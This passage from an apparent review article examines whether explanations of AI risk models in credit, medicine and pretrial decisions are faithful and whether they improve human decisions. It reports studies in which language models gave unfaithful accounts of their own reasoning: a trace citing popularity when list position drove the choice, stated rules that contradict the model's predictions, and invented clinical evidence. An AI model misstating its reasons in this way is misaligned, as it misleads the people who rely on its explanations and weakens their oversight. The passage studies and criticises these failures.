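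Conversely, a complete description of what causes a model's outputs can be useless to an observer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw weights, which determine its outputs exactly, although nobody can predict those outputs by reading the weights. Simulatability therefore measures whether an explanation is both informative and usable. This measure suits an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision, but a low score does not by itself prove that the explanation is false.

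### Does the result depend on the observer?

Stronger observers gain less from explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after dividing by the room for improvement, which gives normalized gains of 34% and 23%. But the five observers broadly agreed on which models' explanations helped most, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so the ranking of models is more reliable than any single percentage.

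Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give specific explanations of their own behaviour, including which edits to the prompt would change it. They found that these explanations helped weak observers predict the model's behaviour but made strong observers less accurate, because the explanations were confident and often wrong.

None of Mayne and colleagues' observers were people. Hong and Roth's earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), used both people and language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. Even so, a loan officer with two minutes per file may not learn as much from an explanation as Gemini 3 Flash does.

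### What yes-or-no questions about tables leave out

A yes-or-no answer hides changes in the estimated risk. If paying off the cards lowered our applicant's estimate from 0.80 to 0.55, a model that answers "default" above 0.50 would still answer "default", and an explanation that left out the cards would pass the test. The tables also reduce each person to about a dozen named features, so there are few possible causes for an explanation to name. When Mayne and colleagues tested their method on written questions about social stereotypes, the normalized gains were only 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

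Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations on a much wider range of behaviour, taken mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An AI agent looked for surprising responses, edited the prompts and measured how often each behaviour occurred. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the original names had evidently caused the errors.

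Observers then had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Before any special training, the explanations from the two models tested did not help any of the five observers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this differs from Mayne's result because Mayne's study used decisions about tables, while theirs used odd behaviour or mistakes on open-ended prompts. They chose surprising behaviour on purpose, so their result may understate how well models explain routine decisions.

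Reasoning traces could mislead in the same way. When a user asked Qwen 3 8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

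## How well do these models assess credit and medical risk?

An estimate can be inaccurate even when its explanation is faithful. Studies of real loans and patients compare the models' estimates with actual outcomes, and some also check the explanations.

### Ranking and calibration

Studies of risk models usually measure ranking quality by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). In credit, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen applicant who repaid. Suppose two applicants who defaulted had estimates of 0.80 and 0.40, and three who repaid had estimates of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The defaulter has the higher estimate in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

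The AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. If the lender halved every estimate, the AUC would still be 0.83, although our applicant's 0.80 would become 0.40. A model is well calibrated if its estimates match actual rates, so that about 80 of every 100 applicants with an estimate of 0.80 default. A lender that refuses the riskiest tenth of applicants can manage with a good ranking, but one that uses the estimates to set interest rates also needs good calibration.

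### A yardstick from credit scoring

FICO's Explainable Machine Learning Challenge used about 10,000 records of homeowners with home equity credit lines. The task was to use 23 facts from each homeowner's credit record to predict whether they would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months, as about half did.

The entry from Rudin's group, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe in full, sorts the facts into ten groups such as late payments and length of credit history. A small model for each group estimates the risk of default from that group alone, and a final formula combines the ten estimates:

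risk for group k = σ(constant + points for the facts in group k)

final risk = σ(constant + α₁ × risk for group 1 + … + α₁₀ × risk for group 10)

As before, σ turns a score into a probability. Suppose a version for our loan file has three groups and a constant of −2.0.

| Group | Risk from this group alone | Weight α | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Card balances | 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
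| Employment | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The total is 1.4, so the final estimate is σ(1.4) = 0.80. If the applicant paid off enough debt to cut the card group's risk to 0.30, the final estimate would fall to 0.58.

The model adds points when an input falls past set thresholds. One input is an outside credit score, where a higher number means a safer borrower. The model adds 0.768 points if this score is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, and further amounts below 71 and 64. None of these amounts can be negative, so a worse score can never reduce the estimated risk. Chen and colleagues impose the same kind of constraint on other inputs whose direction of effect is clear, such as length of credit history.

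They compared the model with others by training on nine tenths of the records and testing on the rest, ten times over.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | Thresholds | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive model | Thresholds | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | Thresholds | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | Thresholds | 73.1% | 0.800 |
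| XGBoost | Original numbers | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Two-layer neural network | Original numbers | 68.4% | 0.750 |

In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin rounds the best black-box results to 73% accuracy and an AUC of 0.80. The additive model's lead over the black boxes is smaller than the typical variation between the ten test sets, so it is fair to call them tied. Most of the differences in the table come from the thresholds, which also helped the black boxes. IBM's winning entry used only six questions and was right 71.8% of the time, but its AUC was just 0.62.

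The additive model predicts from its explanation in the strict sense, because its final formula uses only the ten group risks. It also avoids the hidden codes that can develop in extractive models. No part of it processes the whole file to select what to pass on, so card balances cannot influence the risk number for missed payments.

The contributions are calculated exactly, but the choice of "main reason" to give an applicant depends on the comparison. Chen and colleagues pick out the groups with the largest contributions, which would put card balances first in the example. But suppose a typical applicant has a card risk of 0.70 and a missed-payment risk of 0.20. Card balances add only 0.12 more to our applicant's score than to the typical applicant's, while missed payments add 1.0 more, so missed payments would come first. The outside credit score is also opaque, so an applicant who was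 told it was the main reason would learn very little.

Chen and colleagues also offer short rules, for example that the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose accounts averaged less than 48 months old. These rules are post-hoc summaries of the model's past predictions. FICO's experts judged the whole system and gave it the company's Recognition Award, which is some evidence that professionals would find it useful, but not that applicants would.

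None of the scores in the table measures calibration, which matters here because FICO selected people who were already at risk. Suppose the evidence in a file multiplies the odds of default by 4. In a group where half of the people default, the odds rise from 1 to 4, a probability of 0.80. In a group where 10% default, the odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 0.31. A lender that used the model on ordinary applicants without adjusting it would overestimate their risk and refuse many of them as a result.

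### Language models on loan records

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) tested three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 396,000 loans that the American company LendingClub arranged between 2007 and 2016. The models estimated the chance of repayment from 21 facts about each loan, with no examples of past loans to learn from. The researchers compared them with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and was trained on 80% of the loans.

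LightGBM reached an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma 2, 0.65 for Llama 3.1 and 0.61 for Qwen 2.5. Combining LightGBM with Gemma lowered the AUC to 0.70. The language models' results are respectable for systems that weren't trained on the task, but their inputs included LendingClub's own letter grade for each loan's risk. Gemma and Llama relied on this grade more than on any other input, so they may largely have repeated the company's assessment.

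AlMarri and colleagues asked for the probability first and a brief explanation second, so these explanations are post-hoc. To compare stated reasons with measured influence, they used a different prompt to ask whether a feature helps or harms an application, without reference to any particular loan. They then measured each feature's influence using SHAP on 250 loans.

The researchers discuss two features in detail. All three models described a high debt-to-income ratio as counting against a borrower. This matched the measured effect for Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's estimates of repayment rose at high ratios. For LendingClub's finer sub-grade, all three models' statements matched the measurements. One mismatch in six comparisons is weak evidence of how often language models misstate their reasons, and even weaker evidence about their explanations of individual loans. The researchers also estimated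 the SHAP values from only four random orderings of the features per loan.

In LightGBM, a higher interest rate unexpectedly raised the estimated probability that the borrower would repay. This is probably because LendingClub charged riskier borrowers more, so the grade already contained most of the interest rate's information about risk. From a faithful explanation, some borrowers would learn that their high interest rate had counted in their favour, which few would find plausible. Constraints like those in the FICO entry would prevent such reversals, and they did not reduce accuracy there.

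These language models are small and date from 2024. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, on a different skill. The model had to learn a pattern from labelled examples in the prompt and use it to label new cases, in one reply and without tools.

Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the columns of 11 standard datasets with varying numbers of random mixtures of those columns. As the number of columns grew, the language model became less accurate, while eight classical methods held steady or improved. With about 16 or more columns, the language model did no better on most datasets than a rule that always gives the most common answer. When the researchers put the answer in one of 60 columns, the model could find and copy it, so trouble reading the table does not explain the drop in accuracy.

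Both credit datasets have more than 20 columns, so the result is relevant to lending, but it has limits. A language model has learned a good deal about what high card balances imply, which doesn't help it with a random mixture of columns that has no meaning. A model with access to tools could also write code that trains a method like LightGBM, but any reasons it then wrote would be a post-hoc account of another model's prediction. Training a language model on the task can help too, as with ReSS, which slightly outperformed tree-based models at predicting default. Garnelo and Czarnecki have an interest in the outcome because they also wrote the white paper for Nexus, a competing model built for tables.

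To check for memorised data, researchers removed all examples of one class from the prompt, so the model could not learn from the prompt that the class existed. Opus 4.6 still gave the original labels for a well-known breast cancer dataset almost perfectly. A model's good score on public patient data may therefore come from memorisation.

They also asked the model to state the rule it had used on 20 simpler tasks with only two columns, and drew the boundary each rule implied. In 6 tasks, both the predictions and the stated rule matched the true pattern. In 4, the predictions largely matched it but the rule did not. In the other 10, neither matched.

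The four mixed cases are the clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations, because the stated rule would lead to different predictions from the model's. The ten failures are harder to interpret, because Garnelo and Czarnecki compared the predictions and the rules with the true pattern, and a wrong rule could still have produced the wrong predictions.

### Evidence from patient notes

Medical researchers distinguish predicting the risk of future illness from diagnosing illness that is already present. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) make this distinction in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, a review of 89 studies, and criticize the field for not routinely having clinicians check the explanations.

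McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, did have clinicians check them. Their system estimates whether doctors will later diagnose an intensive-care patient with cancer, pneumonia or fluid in the lungs (pulmonary edema). Whereas CHiLL, from the same research group, reduced each record to answers to fixed questions, this system predicts from short written pieces of evidence:

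1. A language model, Flan-T5, reads each earlier note and answers questions such as whether the patient is at risk of pneumonia. If the answer is yes, it writes a snippet of evidence.
2. A smaller network, ClinicalBERT, gives each snippet a separate score for each condition.
3. A formula averages the scores and adds a constant b, which reflects how common the condition is.

For E snippets with scores s₁ to s_E, the estimate is

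p = σ(b + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_E) / E)

This is an explain-then-predict model because the prediction uses only the snippets, their dates and the questions that produced them. The formula is also easy to adapt to a hospital where a condition is rarer, because only b has to change if the evidence means the same thing there.

If the model were applied to lending and 30% of applicants defaulted, b would be −0.85. Suppose the missed payments score 3.2, the card balances 4.9 and the long employment −1.4. The average is 2.23, and the estimate is 0.80. If the language model adds a fourth snippet about the applicant's favourite colour, and it scores 0, the average falls to 1.68 and the estimate to 0.70, although the new snippet is irrelevant. McInerney and colleagues chose an average because it worked better than a sum when the number of snippets varied, but averaging makes the estimate depend on how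 much the language model writes as well as on the evidence.

Black-box models predicted no better than the additive formula when given the same snippets. Models given sentences from the whole record usually did better than those given snippets, so any loss of accuracy came from condensing the notes, not from the simple formula.

Four clinicians from the research team reviewed 24 cases, working quickly as they would on a ward. They rated 37.8% of the system's top snippets as useful, compared with 25.6% of raw sentences from the notes. When the researchers sorted the snippets by the language model's confidence instead of by their effect on the estimate, the clinicians rated 24.2% as useful. Each percentage is based on only 53 to 56 snippets, and one clinician preferred both alternatives to the system's usual selection.

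A later check of the snippets that did not copy the notes word for word found five that were partly or wholly invented, three of which the clinicians had rated as useful. A typical error was to report a bleeding growth in the bowel that the patient no longer had. A doctor would have to open the original note to recognise such a snippet as false, and the system is supposed to make that unnecessary.

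The evidence changed a clinician's assessment in seven cases, and in two of those the clinician raised the likelihood of a condition that did appear in later notes. In one of the two, the snippet described an irregular heartbeat and ended, "The patient is at risk of pulmonary edema." The language model had read the whole note, and that last sentence is its own conclusion, which could influence both the doctor and ClinicalBERT more than the heartbeat. The prompt makes this label leakage more likely by asking why the patient is at risk.

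### Evidence for a risk level set in advance

In a shared task at the 2024 workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology (CLPsych), research teams looked for evidence for a person's suicide risk level without having to predict the level (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task*). They received the posts of 125 people on a Reddit forum about suicide, along with each person's risk level, which experts had assigned after reading the posts. The teams used language models to highlight passages that supported the level and to summarise them. Two graduate students in clinical psychology had marked the reference passages for comparison.

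Fifteen teams took part. The organisers mainly scored recall, which measures how closely the highlights covered the meaning of the reference passages, on a scale up to 1. The best score was 0.944, but that team highlighted far more text than the students. A penalty for extra length lowered its score to 0.489, while another team's score fell only from 0.886 to 0.784. For a crisis worker with hundreds of posts to read, the shorter highlights might well be more useful.

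The scores measure something closer to plausibility, not faithfulness, because the systems did not predict anything. The highlights may not show why the original experts chose a risk level, because different people marked them afterwards. Chim and colleagues say the task cannot support claims that the evidence explains suicide risk. A further test could give the systems a wrong risk level and check whether they find equally convincing evidence for it. *Beyond Risk Prediction* (2026) is about tying suicide risk assessments to evidence and verifying the psychosocial factors involved.

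### Rules learned from patient records

In *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rules and revise them after it made mistakes, much as in Li's RashomonLLM. Their Reflective Cognitive Architecture (RCA) adds a step that checks the rules against statistics for all the training patients.

One example concerns blood clots caused by catheters in cancer patients. An early rule predicted a clot for anyone on chemotherapy who had a catheter and a level of D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting) above 0.50. It wrongly predicted a clot for a patient with a level of 0.58, so the model wrote a narrow exception that fitted hardly anyone else. The check then compared this exception with the whole group, in which a quarter of the patients without clots had levels above 1.12. It widened the exception to levels below 1.12 if a measure of inflammation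 was normal.

This is a sensible way to adapt textbook thresholds to a particular group of patients. However, RCA produces the prediction and explanation together from the patient's record, the rules and the group statistics, rather than deriving the prediction from the explanation. Removing the step that learns from mistakes lowered one version's accuracy on diabetes from 74.7% to 68.7%, so the rules affect the predictions. But Shao and colleagues did not test whether a prediction depends on the reasons in its explanation.

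They report that RCA, running on GPT-4.1, was 87.3% accurate at predicting clots, compared with 74.6% for CatBoost, a model made of decision trees. Only 32 of the 315 patients in the data had clots, however, and accuracy means little when one answer is so common. The published scores fit only a test set of 63 patients with four clots, and they imply these counts:

| Model | Patients classified correctly | Clots found | False alarms |
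|---|---|---|---|
| RCA with GPT-4.1 | 55 of 63 | 1 of 4 | 5 |
| RCA with Qwen 2.5 | 49 of 63 | 2 of 4 | 12 |
| CatBoost | 47 of 63 | 2 of 4 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 235B alone | 13 of 63 | 4 of 4 | 50 |
| Always "no clot" | 59 of 63 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The most accurate version of RCA missed three of the four clots and was less accurate than always answering "no clot", though four clots are too few to rank the models. On diabetes, the better version of RCA classified two more of the 83 patients correctly than CatBoost did. On heart disease, RCA reached 74.6% and the best competing model 60.1%, but about 80% of the patients did not have the disease.

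Three doctors gave scores out of 10 to explanations from five of the systems, and a language model scored the rest. For the clot data, the doctors gave Qwen 3 235B an average of 8.81 for logic, slightly more than the 8.59 for RCA with GPT-4.1. Yet Qwen had predicted clots for 54 of the 63 patients, and 50 of those predictions were wrong, so most of its explanations evidently made a coherent case for the wrong answer.

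When clinicians directly compared explanations from the same two approaches, they preferred RCA's for logic 78% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the scores. The paper reports three clinicians in its text but five in a table. Shao and colleagues argue that accuracy and good explanations come from the same deep understanding of the data, but they also report finding no direct link between their accuracy results and explanation scores.

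One of RCA's explanations was useful because it flagged a probable data-entry error. A patient's record gave a haemoglobin level of 1,350, more than ten times the average, and the explanation included a request for someone to check the value. A lender could benefit from the same kind of warning if a clerk typed 920% instead of 92% for our applicant's card balances.

### Tests on later outcomes

Both credit datasets record whether borrowers repaid, but the researchers split the records at random, so the training and test loans came from the same years. A lender has to use past loans to predict whether future borrowers will repay, perhaps in a different economy. The data also cover only people who received credit. Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid, although a new model would have to assess people like them.

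McInerney and colleagues' study most closely followed the order of events in practice. They picked a moment in each patient's record, made predictions from the notes before it, and compared them with diagnoses in the notes after it. A language model extracted those diagnoses, and clinicians judged about 80% or more of them correct. RCA's diabetes and heart disease data record who had the disease, so predicting it is closer to diagnosis than to risk prediction, in Mesinovic and colleagues' terms. None of these studies made predictions for new applicants or patients and then waited for the outcome.

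Lenders already use scores structured like the FICO challenge model. Chen and colleagues note that the ordinary FICO score combines five groups of facts, with payment history making up 35% of the score and amounts owed 30%. They also mention an explainable neural network product from the credit agency Equifax and a type of additive model from the bank Wells Fargo. Both are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with black boxes.

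Secrecy also limits what borrowers can learn from the reasons they receive. Chen and colleagues describe a credit agency that praises a customer for using little credit and warns the same customer about having too few accounts. The customer could act on both comments by opening a new account and barely using it, but could not tell whether that would raise the score.

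## Do explanations improve the decisions of people who use risk scores?

A judge, doctor or caseworker has to predict something about a person and already has the model's estimate, whereas an observer in a simulatability test only has to predict the model's output. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) write in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?* that explanations should, in theory, help people find the model's errors, correct for its biases and combine its reasoning with their own. A good explanation would help people decide whether to follow the score or overrule it.

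Suppose a loan officer receives the estimate of 0.80 with the explanation that the applicant's card balances are at 92% of their limits. If the applicant's card statement shows 29%, she should overrule the estimate, and if it shows 92%, she has more reason to follow it. She can err by rejecting a good estimate or following a bad one. Following bad estimates because a model produced them is called overreliance.

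### Pretrial risk scores

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) asked 559 online workers how likely defendants were to commit another crime before trial. Each worker judged 30 real defendants from the COMPAS data. One group saw only the defendant's profile, and another also saw the score from a model that used six facts, such as age and prior convictions. Four more groups saw the profile, the score and a post-hoc explanation.

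Two of the explanations were factual and used SHAP. One listed every factor that raised or lowered the score, and the other listed only the strongest factor in each direction. The remaining two were counterfactual, and showed three altered profiles that would have switched the model's answer between high and low risk. The "diverse" version could change any of the six facts, while the "selective" version could change only three.

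If f is a worker's estimate as a probability, and o is 1 for a new crime and 0 for none, the worker earns 1 − (f − o)². An estimate of 0.80 earns 0.96 if the crime happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The last column shows how far each group closed the gap between unaided workers and the model. (The 0.71 follows from the other published figures.)

| What workers had | Average score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
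| Profile only | 0.71 | 0% |
| Profile and risk score | 0.76 | 56% |
| Risk score and all factors | 0.76 | 54% |
| Risk score and strongest factors | 0.75 | 47% |
| Risk score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
| Risk score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% |
| Model alone | 0.80 | 100% |

Workers shown any of the explanations did no better than workers shown only the score, and no group did as well as the model. Most groups rated their explanations as moderately to very useful, but workers who found them more useful were no more accurate.

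The one encouraging result came from cases where the model had wrongly classified a defendant as high or low risk. In these cases, workers who saw diverse counterfactuals did significantly better than workers who saw only the score. One worker described lowering an estimate when the defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower one. This is a sensible use of a counterfactual, because it takes into account that the score was borderline. But Ibrahim and colleagues ran many statistical tests, so one success among four kinds of explanation could be due to chance.

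Yacoby and colleagues interviewed eight sitting judges, rather than online workers, in two US states that use the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool with nine inputs, much like the tables Rudin recommends. The judges thought aloud while deciding whether to release invented defendants. They first saw the tool's recommendation, then a list of single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient.

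The lists of hypothetical changes did not affect the judges' decisions. At first the judges took the changes for facts about the defendant. Some were confused because one set of changes led to a more lenient recommendation and another to a stricter one, and one judge asked which set described the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. The four judges who had received extra training on how to use the lists reacted the same way. One judge said, though, that a large jump in the recommendation after a small change would raise doubts about the tool.

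The sample of eight judges is small, but the result is important because the explanations were accurate. The researchers had tested every possible single change and recorded the tool's recommendation for each. A judge who detained someone because of a hypothetical conviction would have misread a true statement about the model. A loan officer could make the same mistake with "the estimate would be 0.43 if card balances were below 90%".

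### Child welfare screening

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 screeners in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. A model gives each case a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years. When the screeners tried the score without explanations, they tended to disregard it if it conflicted with their intuition. One team wished they knew "how we got to the score."

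The researchers built several displays, and 13 screeners tested them in a total of 73 case analyses. The screeners' favourite was a list of how much each factor raised or lowered the score, which they called helpful in 91.8% of the analyses. They called a tool for changing the inputs and recalculating the score helpful in only 16.4%.

These are the screeners' own reports, and the study did not measure whether their decisions improved. The factor values were also synthetic. Twelve data and social scientists with no screening experience liked the list almost as much (90.7%), but they reported relying heavily on the model in 46.4% of cases, versus 15.6% for the screeners. One of the scientists wrote that they had no idea what was going on in a case, so they deferred completely to the model.

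An accurate list can also make screeners distrust the model without good reason. In *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021), Zytek explains that three earlier reports of abuse may lower a child's score because the average child in the data has more than three. A screener might conclude that the model is broken. At the time, Zytek's team was still planning to study the effect on decisions.

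### Doctors and language models

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ran the experiment closest to explain-then-predict. They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis. GPT-4 still had access to the case when it gave its diagnosis, so the step-by-step version fits only the looser meaning of "explain-then-predict".

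| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Reasoning, then diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain, and that gain was also significantly larger than those from the other formats.

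Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated GPT-4's mistakes less often than those who saw the ranked list, but about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was wrong and 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was right, so they may not have been checking the reasoning closely.

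Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned first. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But it had no significant advantage on the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Those cases exclude many where help could have mattered most, so it remains unclear whether showing the reasoning helped beyond improving the advice.

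*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that retrieves passages from medical textbooks and guidelines and answers from them. This also resembles explain-then-predict, although the model still has the question and its own medical knowledge. 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw the system's answer, judged whether the cited passages supported it, and could change their own.

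Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they reacted depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one passage supported the system's answer:

| Starting position | Good response | Passage seemed to support the answer | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right | Adopt the system's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
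| Physician right, system wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Accuracy rose overall because the system was right and the physician wrong in 171 decisions, and the reverse was true in only 48. If a loan officer and a model were equally accurate at predicting default, the two situations would be equally common. At the rates in the table, convincing evidence would then cause more errors than it prevented, because resistance to wrong answers falls by 57 points and adoption of right ones rises by only 43.

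That calculation assumes that the passages caused the difference, which the study can't establish. The physicians themselves judged the passages, and those who were already unsure may have been more willing to find support in them. The study also had no group that received answers without passages, and some physicians might have corrected themselves just by thinking again.

### Overreliance

People also follow wrong advice that has no convincing explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

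Training may not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Those with access to correct advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, although they were free to ignore it.

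In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), a model predicted students' academic success from race and gender alone, although their grades were available. Participants agreed with most of its predictions whichever explanation they received, even when all they knew about the model was that computer scientists had made it and what it had predicted in eight cases. The few who objected could not accurately say what was wrong with the model.

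An explanation can add to this tendency. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 online participants predict people's incomes or whether students would pass a course. All participants received GPT-4o's predictions, and three of the four groups for each task also received written explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o made each prediction before explaining it, so the explanations were post-hoc.

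The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. Participants followed the predictions more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the increase appeared to come from wrong predictions. Participants learned the right answer after every decision, so they could notice how often GPT-4o failed, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether an applicant defaults.

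A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none because it directs attention to the wrong place. Suppose again that a clerk typed 92% instead of 29% for the card balances, which produced the 0.80. If the loan officer sees only the score, she has to read the whole file and might notice the mistake. If a faithful explanation cites the card balances, she knows which figure to compare with the card statement. If an unfaithful explanation cites the two missed payments instead, she checks them, finds they are real, and accepts the wrong score with more confidence than before.

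None of these experiments gave people a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of the same wrong score, so the size of this effect is unknown. Chanda and colleagues cite a related study in which citations increased people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were random. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning traces carry a particular risk because they look like the product of a rigorous process. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were wrong.

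### Explanations that people can check

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the clearest benefit from explanations, using logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw explanations from a language model were right 72.5% of the time. These explanations also helped when the AI was wrong, raising participants' accuracy from 27.5% to 47.5%. Explanations by human experts helped less, raising overall accuracy to 55.5%.

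The type of question probably accounts for much of the difference from Marusich's results. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an explanation and find the one that fails. When the task is to predict income, the explanation that a man probably earns a high income because he is a manager may be true even if the prediction is wrong. Predicting loan default is more like predicting income. A loan officer can check that a borrower missed two payments, but not that two missed payments justify a risk score of 0.80.

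An explain-then-predict model could let people check more of the estimate. In the earlier model with three yes-or-no questions, correcting the clerk's mistake lowers the estimate to 0.43. Correcting the reason given in a post-hoc explanation would not by itself change the score. None of these studies used a strict explain-then-predict model, so none tested how well people would make such corrections. Their results on overreliance should apply more directly to these models, because a reader who sees only the finished text cannot tell whether the model wrote it before or after its prediction.

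A warning separate from the explanation may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with deliberate errors in the advice on three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, produced by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one helped.

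### Experiments with real loans

Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both extensive information about applicants and the model's explanations. Lu and Zhang report that this combination made evaluators rethink their judgements, reduced gender bias and drew attention to patterns they had overlooked. This supports the idea that explanations work best when people have information to check them against. In another field experiment by Lu, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

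Explanations also can't improve decisions if people avoid them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants decided on real loans of $10,000 with the help of an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants overruled it more often. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these seemed purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics, which suggests that they preferred not to know about the bias.

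## What explanations do the law and bank supervisors ask for?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles applicants to specific reasons when an American lender refuses them credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules, describes two aims Congress had when it added this requirement in 1976 (*Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, 2022). The first was to discourage discrimination, which is less likely when lenders know they must explain themselves. The second was to help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake. Reasons must be faithful to serve either aim, and applicants must also be able to use them.

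### The duty to give reasons

Under the CFPB's Regulation B (*§ 1002.9 Notifications*), a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A written refusal, called an adverse action notice, must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't only cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A letter telling our applicant only that the estimated risk was 0.80 and the limit was 0.50 would break this rule.

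The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, requires that reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors in that system and may not leave out any principal reason. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

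This is very close to faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and it takes priority over plausibility. A lender whose model penalised an old car can't cite missed payments instead just because they sound more sensible. However, the lender only has to name the factor, not explain how or why it counted against the applicant. For our applicant, "card balances" would be enough, and the lender wouldn't have to mention the 92%.

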